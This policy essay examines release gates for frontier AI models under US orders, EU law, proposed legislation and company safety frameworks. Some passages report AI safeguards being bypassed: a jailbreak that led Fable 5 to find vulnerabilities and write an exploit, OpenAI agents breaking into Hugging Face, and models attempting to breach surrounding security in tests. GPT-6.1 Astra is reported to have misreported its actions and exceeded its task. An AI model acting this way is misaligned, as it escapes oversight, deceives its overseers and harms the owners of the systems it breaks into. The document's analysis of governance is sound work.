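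Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model it is building would be covered. If the model would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with officials. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

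The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It therefore lacks the decisive parts of a release gate. It has a trigger and a test, but it sets no pass criterion and gives nobody the power to hold a model back, so a developer can release a model even after an alarming result.

Early access is still useful against hacking, because defenders can repair many software flaws in a month. It would help much less against a biological weapon, since a new vaccine or treatment usually takes far longer to develop.

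The order doesn't mention biology, and its threshold concerns only cyber capability. A developer's finding that its model has crossed CB-1 or High doesn't by itself make it a covered model. The NSA will probably see most biologically flagged models anyway, because the strongest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, tend to be good at both biology and hacking. But the benchmark would measure their hacking ability, and a specialized biology model with little skill at hacking would not be covered.

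Developers can offer the government biological tests outside the order. Several already had agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for testing before release. These agreements are also voluntary.

### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

Officials met the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of hacking ability.

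The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the White House does not appear to have published it since. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive". The order doesn't tell officials to include biological tests. They may have added some, but outsiders can't check.

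It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on them. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who sees the results and what happens after a bad one. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Large companies had seen a preview, but most open-source developers had not. A company that knows the rules can prepare for them, so the secrecy gives large companies an advantage unrelated to safety.

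### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, it received a government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

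The June 2026 order was the first known case of the US government using export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The firm warned customers that they might be using the model without realizing it, through software that sends requests to it automatically.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a broader worry in the administration that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. None of the reported reasons concerned biology.

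Anthropic suggested that the directive might have resulted from a "misunderstanding". It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic replied more fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could also produce the one exploit. If the comparison is right, this is a strong form of the marginal-risk argument, because suspending Fable 5 took nothing away from an attacker who could use another model. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Officials could reasonably have worried about what else the same technique might unlock.

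Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear what standard Fable 5 had failed to meet on 12 June.

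On 26 June the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after suspending it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that he had lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. None of these conditions requires a future model to achieve a specific result.

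Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to both models and safeguards when a model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security. That wording could include biology. The company is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the severity of "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale has four criteria:

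- how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of harmful task it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Such a scale would give officials a reason to cite when they act, but someone would still have to decide which score justifies withdrawing a model. The first criterion also compares the model with existing tools, including weaker AI models, so the same technique would score lower as other models improved.

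### The Cato Institute's criticism

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes government approval of AI models but considered this episode worse. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He says the FDA at least has an established process, technical grounds for its decisions and oversight by Congress, while Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

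His main complaint is justified. Anthropic later explained what Amazon had found, but neither it nor the government has published a standard that another developer could use to predict the next suspension. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty that month, when it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

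Londoño is less convincing when he says the episode shows that companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse the voluntary tests. Anthropic had not refused, and by his own account it said it had tested the model with officials and been assured that the model was safe. The episode suggests instead that taking part offers little protection, which gives companies less reason to volunteer.

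A government may need to act within hours, before it can fully explain why, especially if a model is helping someone make a weapon. But export controls are poorly suited to that emergency, because they apply to foreign nationals and a biological attacker could be a US citizen. The directive stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign nationals.

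### What EU law requires before release

Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over Fable 5 as a "kill switch", according to Sobhan, and argued that Europe needed AI of its own. The European Union also has the legal power to remove a model from its market. Unlike the June order, EU rules explicitly cover chemical and biological risk.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect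 the model against theft. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release.

The details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to show compliance in another way. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks form one of four categories that every signatory must assess. For a model with biological risk, the developer has to take these steps:

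1. Define levels of risk in advance, in measurable terms, and say which are acceptable.
2. Test the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff. It may do without outsiders if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified.
3. Release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for error.
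4. Send the Commission's AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for going ahead.

The report is due by the time the model reaches the market. A developer acting in good faith who sends an interim version at once can submit the full report up to 15 working days later. The regulator may therefore see the complete evidence only after the model is on the market.

The obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

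This is closer to a release gate than anything in the June order, since the developer must run tests and justify its decision, and someone else can reverse it. A developer under investigation also has rights that Anthropic lacked on 12 June, including the right to respond before the Commission fines it and to go to court. But the developer still writes the pass criterion and applies it first, so the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in company policies can end up in the documents it sends to the Commission. The Commission's strongest power, to recall a model, also works only for hosted models.

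### Proposals for a binding US gate

Developers and campaigners have proposed laws to replace the voluntary US system. They disagree mainly about who could stop a model and how strong the evidence would have to be.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines, clause by clause, a proposal that OpenAI published in June. CAISI would have to evaluate a leading model before release, including for biological risk, but could not block it, so the evaluation could only inform or embarrass the developer. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Even the US drug law of 1938 let officials block a product if they objected in time.

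In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed giving a government agency ways to block or deter dangerous releases. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons, and publish the results. An independent evaluator would regularly review each developer's risk assessment and say publicly whether it agreed. No outsider did this for Anthropic's conclusions about the biological risks of Mythos 5.1.

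Anthropic offered several options for enforcement. In one, the agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. To limit abuse of these powers, the law might require the agency to go to court and bar it from acting on its own view of the risk.

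Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and offered it to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes a stricter condition for blocking a model. The bill would require a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A biological weapon is one of three causes that would qualify. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, and a federal judge would decide.

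The word "imminent" could make this power hard to use for biological risk. An attacker might need months to obtain materials and make an agent after getting a model's help, so officials would struggle to show that harm was imminent. The draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government, while Anthropic's internal policy puts it on the company. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, but under the bill the same doubt would favour release. A reason for the difference is that a company that is too cautious with its own model loses some sales, whereas a government with a loose standard could punish a company it dislikes.

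*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the government a larger role in judging developers' safety policies. The government would set minimum safety standards for each policy, including for biological threats, and could never lower the level of protection. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its policy and whether the policy is good enough. Private evaluators might later take over much of the compliance checking, but they could never take over judging the policy itself. The rules would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

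ARI's most important rule for an uncertain biological flag is that development or release should stop until the government and the developer resolve any dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate. That puts the burden of proof on the developer. For dangers that the standards missed, senior officials could order an immediate halt, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

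| | Biological risk covered? | Check before release | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Not by its threshold | Voluntary government access | Nobody, under the order itself |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Developer's tests and report | The Commission |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes | Compulsory government evaluation, with a deadline | Nobody |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | Developer's tests, with regular outside review | A government agency, possibly only through a court |
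| ARI's blueprint | Yes | Government standards and examinations | The government, with court review of emergency orders |

In Congress, the most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Developers would not need the secretary's permission to release a model, so this power is not a release gate. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, but only after an incident. Incidents during structured testing would not count, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

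Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 comes closer to a gate. Independent auditors would have to verify that a developer meets federal safeguards, including standards for chemical and biological threats, before it releases a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that senators from both parties had also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

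The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. President Trump can still veto a bill, so the Democratic majorities don't guarantee a law.

### The case against a compulsory gate

Londoño fears that officials with the power to approve models would favour large companies, punish political enemies and leave everyone else uncertain about the rules. AI models also produce text and images, so a government could use safety as a pretext for controlling what people say. The Fable 5 episode makes these fears more credible, but it also shows that officials can stop a release even without a licensing law. Londoño wants Congress to pass a narrow law with clear criteria and limits on regulators' power.

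Khan objects that evaluators have not agreed on methods even for biological capability, and that OpenAI's proposal never defines the "severe risk" its evaluations are supposed to find. She warns that Congress could cancel state AI laws long before the federal replacement works. She also suspects that compulsory audits and evaluations could become a burden on start-ups trying to compete with the largest developers. The high thresholds in Anthropic's and ARI's proposals would spare most start-ups, but they would also exempt a small company whose model is unusually good at biology.

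The government also lacks the staff for the work. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and now reports informally to the White House. Khan counts roughly five leading developers, so CAISI has about $2 million a year for each. With these resources, a compulsory review by CAISI would either delay every release or become a formality.

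Money and staff are easier to provide than agreed methods, and Congress could require releases to wait for the review only once the centre was able to do it. The centre's independence would be harder to secure. If officials who want the country to release models faster can alter its findings, companies and the public have little reason to trust a pass. ARI would protect examiners from industry pressure by rotating them and restricting their moves to and from the companies they examine, but those rules would not protect them from White House pressure.

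The administration's main objection to compulsory rules is that they would slow US companies and help China, so the June order begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

### Does the White House accord add a gate?

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's current term for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company promises to monitor its models in areas including biosecurity and chemical threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee both.

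The accord does not add a release gate. The companies did not agree to hold a model until an auditor approves it. The accord sets no pass criterion and gives the government no decision to make. It is voluntary, and suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

It could still make the companies' own gates more reliable. An auditor with access to the traffic records could find a fault like the one that left Anthropic's contractors without biological classifiers, if the auditor checks the running system as well as the written policy.

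The administration and the companies set deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each aims to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The auditors will therefore start work about a month before the standards are due.

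## Whether gates hold when a rival may release first

Neither the June order nor the September accord requires a US developer to hold a model back. A company that withholds a model under its own release gate therefore risks a rival releasing a similar one first and winning its customers. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026 with this risk in mind. Yet later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed models even though this put them at some disadvantage.

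### What waiting costs

A purely self-interested developer keeps to its gate when

p × F + s × H > W

The left side is what the developer expects to lose by releasing early. F is the penalty for ignoring the gate, and p is the chance of having to pay it. H is the expected harm that an early release adds, which is the extra chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. The developer bears only a share, s, of that harm. On the right side, W is the cost of waiting, including postponed income and customers who leave for a rival.

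For a large developer, the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 3% of a year's turnover, or about eleven days' revenue. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety policy. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in that much in about 13 minutes. They also report that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

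A developer can still lose less by waiting several weeks than by paying the EU fine, because its older models keep earning money and it loses only the revenue the new model would have added. If the new model would raise revenue by 10%, the maximum fine equals about 110 days of that added revenue. If the developer has an even chance of escaping the fine, the expected fine equals about 55 days.

Suppose this $40 billion company needs 90 days to repair the safeguards on a model that would add $4 billion a year. Releasing it now would add a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the company would bear 5% of the damage. It would also have an even chance of paying the maximum EU fine.

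| | No rival is close | A rival releases first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Company's share of the expected harm | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Postponed income | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Customers lost to the rival | None | $2 billion |
| Cheaper choice for the company | Wait | Release |

The expected harm to everyone is $10 billion in both columns, so waiting would be worthwhile for society even if it cost the company $3 billion. To make the company wait in the second case, the maximum fine would have to rise from 3% of turnover to 12.5%. A rule that also made the rival wait would achieve the same result without a larger fine, because the company would keep its customers.

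A rival's release also weakens the reasons for waiting under the marginal-risk argument, because a second model adds less harm. Halving the added harm in the example reduces the expected loss from an early release to $0.85 billion. The company would then release the model even if it expected to keep every customer.

Besides fining a developer, a regulator may be able to order its model off the market, which would take away the income that made an early release attractive. The European Commission has had that power since August 2026, but it would have to use it before the developer had earned much from the model.

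### Staff, liability and conviction

A developer may also keep to its gate to protect its reputation with the engineers it wants to hire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many recruits joined the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and considers it a strong counterweight to commercial pressure.

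The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the effect, but he warns in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, so it can't establish how large the effect is.

Some independent evidence suggests that companies copy each other's safety practices. OpenAI acknowledges in its Preparedness Framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But copying a report is much less of a burden than matching a three-month delay.

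Liability makes developers bear more of the harm they cause, since victims can sue a company that failed to take reasonable care. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new rules, and says that obeying those rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone is not enough because it leaves incentives misaligned. A pandemic is an extreme example, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns, which is the most it could pay.

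Executives may also hold back a dangerous model, even if their company loses money, because they think releasing it would be wrong. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

Conviction can also be a reason to hurry, because an executive who believes his company is the most careful has a reason to keep it in front. Amodei acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

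### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required Anthropic to halt a model's training once the model crossed a set threshold, unless the company was sure the model was safe.

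Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones, which would then become industry standards or shape new laws. It said only some of this had happened, and cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

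Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. It warned that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It also argued that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that "unilateral commitments" made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

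Anthropic's reasoning resembles the marginal-risk argument for open weights and has the same weakness. Each company's release gives the next company a reason not to hold back its own model.

A member of Anthropic's board defended the change as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would tempt him to steer onto the rocks. A developer sets a pass criterion in advance for much the same reason. A fixed rule is most useful when a rival's release puts a developer that waits at a disadvantage, because the developer is then under most pressure to reinterpret the evidence.

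PC Gamer judged Anthropic's new policy "a long way short" of the old commitment. Stelling and colleagues had already found, in a study of earlier policies, that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly justifying the change, which made it hard for outsiders to tell a reasonable adjustment from a retreat. Anthropic did give its reasons publicly. It also promised to publish a roadmap for its safety work, but outsiders can't learn from a roadmap when the company would stop.

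A developer can often avoid a full pause by blocking only biology. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so it could sell the model to programmers and lawyers while its biological safeguards were still crude. If biology accounted for 5% of the new income in the invented example, blocking it for 90 days would cost about $50 million, compared with $1 billion for a full pause. This smaller loss is a strong reason to think a developer will keep to a gate that covers only biology. However, a block works only while the developer keeps control of the weights.

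### OpenAI's conditions for following a rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It can do so only on four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a model.
2. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
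3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Under these conditions, a rumour that a rival is about to release a model isn't enough to justify the change, and OpenAI can't make the change secretly without breaking its own policy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy, repeats all four conditions.

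But the fourth condition lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone else. Suppose four companies' safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a fifth company's block 60%. If all four had OpenAI's clause, each could lower its rate to 61% and still be more protective than the fifth. The second condition should prevent this, but each company could argue that its own reduction added little risk because attackers already had the fifth company's model. The clause also doesn't require anyone outside OpenAI to agree with its judgment of the overall risk.

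Rivals can affect a decision even if OpenAI never uses the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models and any public evidence about their protections. The framework includes no guidance on how much weight these factors should get. These rules may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

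Competition can also shorten the time for testing without any change to the written rules. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had recently faced reports that its safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation can speed up question sets, but not an uplift trial in a laboratory. Those reports concern earlier models and are poor evidence of what OpenAI does now. In 2026, it twice put safety work ahead of a planned release.

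### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next main model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had concluded this the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI already had reason to worry about its control over its models, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

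The company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It isolated its research systems more thoroughly and expanded its monitoring. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The new standards caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring alone increased the computing needed to run the models it covered by an estimated 20%.

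OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the company gained from the delay. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, based on the Hugging Face attack, a model could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran both tests itself, and Astra may have recognized that the second was a simulation.

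OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The company had followed its rule that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. But the delay was short, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model misreported its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

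Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning that a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which is commercially useful, but OpenAI held it back shortly before its annual developer conference. Anthropic, a close rival, had already released Fable 5.1 that month.

These two decisions are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a loss for safety. They are weaker evidence that a biological gate would hold, because neither was based on biological risk. A model that breaks into computers can damage OpenAI's own systems and expose the company to lawsuits, as the Hugging Face attack had just shown, and a model that misreports its work is a worse product. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may be an excellent product for almost every customer, and most of the people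 it endangers have no connection with the company.

OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than four weeks when the company shelved its successor, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later, on 17 November. A company whose best model was a year old would have lost much more.

OpenAI says its new reviews regularly "slow the pace of model releases", and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example in its November account. Not all of its competitors slowed down with it. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August pause with Meta's faster pace.

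### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei announced that the company would postpone the general release of new advanced models. It had also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. Better protection could help prevent a state from stealing a model with biological abilities, a risk Anthropic had acknowledged for Mythos 5.

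Amodei wrote that these steps had caused "costly delays". Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, so it now also had to answer to outside shareholders. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its share price rose on the news. The rise is evidence against the assumption that investors always punish a delay, but one day's trading can't establish that they reward caution, especially so soon after a listing and in an unsettled market.

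Anthropic described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. No model had failed a named evaluation, and the company chose the length of the delay itself. The delay is therefore better evidence of its managers' intentions than of whether its gate would hold. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not name a test result that would lead to that conclusion.

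### Calls for joint pacing

A developer that knows its rivals will also wait doesn't have to worry about losing customers to them. This is one reason companies that have slowed down want others to do the same. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for the industry to coordinate on common safety standards and said OpenAI would continue its own safety work in the meantime, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

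In September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman endorsed the idea of slowing down and accepting outside evaluation. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators inside the company.

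A company that agrees to wait has to know whether its rivals are waiting too, and their public statements won't cover models they use only internally. Besides testing models, an evaluator inside each company could check whether that company is waiting. The evaluators would need to follow common rules about what to report, or a company might learn of a rival's breach too late to respond.

In November, Amodei set out five elements for a US law:

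- risk assessments, including for models that companies use only internally
- compulsory testing by government agencies or outside organizations
- evaluators inside each company
- a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement
- control over the general pace of development

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic has begun to limit its own speed by waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on later models. Amodei still opposes a general halt to AI development, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

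Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would let China overtake the United States and that the warnings are exaggerated. CBS News reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of human extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accepted that caution was warranted but said the companies should manage the risks themselves. Trump called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

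Sacks's proposal would leave each company facing the same choice as in the invented example. The argument about China is stronger, because a US law wouldn't bind DeepSeek or other Chinese developers. Its strength depends on the length of the delay. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Even if they overestimate its lead, a few weeks spent repairing biological safeguards would give up much less of that lead than a year-long halt. A US company that blocks only dangerous biology can also keep competing on everything else.

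Joint pacing would also benefit the companies already ahead, since a rule that slows everyone makes it harder for others to catch up. That is a reason to let someone other than the leading companies set the pace, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. Mowshowitz worries that rules based on current best practice would still be too weak.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the AI gates with the older gates for medicines, aircraft and pathogen research.

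| Gate | Who decides | Who bears the burden of proof | Do rivals face the same gate? | What bypassing it costs | How it gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | The FDA | The company | Yes | The right to sell the drug | Reviewers rushed to meet deadlines, and the FDA changed its basis for approving aducanumab |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA, relying partly on Boeing's employees | Boeing before approval; in practice, its critics afterwards | Yes, though older designs can keep some older rules | The right to sell the aircraft | Key FAA staff did not know how MCAS had changed |
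| Pathogen research, 2017 | The funding agency | The researcher, but only after a referral | No, only research with HHS funding | At most, federal funding | Agencies referred only three proposals in about five years |
| Anthropic | The company | The company, less strictly for CB-2 | No | Mainly reputation, with possible fines | Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and its classifiers were off for contractors |
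| OpenAI | Its chief executive | The company | No | Mainly reputation, with possible fines | It held in 2026, but OpenAI may loosen it after a rival's release |
| DeepSeek | The company | The company, for its most capable models | No | Mainly reputation | The levels shift when others release stronger models |
| US order of June 2026 | Nobody can refuse a release | Nobody | Only those that volunteer | Nothing | It never had the power to hold a model |
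| EU AI Act | The developer, then the Commission | The developer | Yes, within the EU | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the EU market | Too early to tell |

No company in the first two cases sold its product without approval. A company that did so would have lost the whole US market, and its rivals needed approval too. The gates failed because FDA reviewers had too little time and the FAA knew too little about the aircraft. Competition still did damage, since Boeing wanted to match Airbus and so had a reason to play down MCAS. A gate that applies to all competitors stops them from going around the regulator, but they can still rush or mislead it.

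A company or funding agency that applied its own gate could change the rule or decide that it didn't apply. Anthropic changed its rule by dropping its pledge, while NIH decided that the federal review didn't apply to a coronavirus grant. The table therefore supports a common gate with an outside decision-maker, provided that the decision-maker has enough time and information to judge the evidence.

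Eight cases support that conclusion only weakly. The 737 MAX and aducanumab are famous because something went wrong, so the sample is not random. Successful gates attract less attention, and outsiders may never hear of a model that a developer quietly abandoned. The drug and aircraft gates are also decades older than the AI ones, and they deal with harms that investigators can usually trace and count. The table cannot show how much of the difference comes from binding every rival and how much comes from experience.

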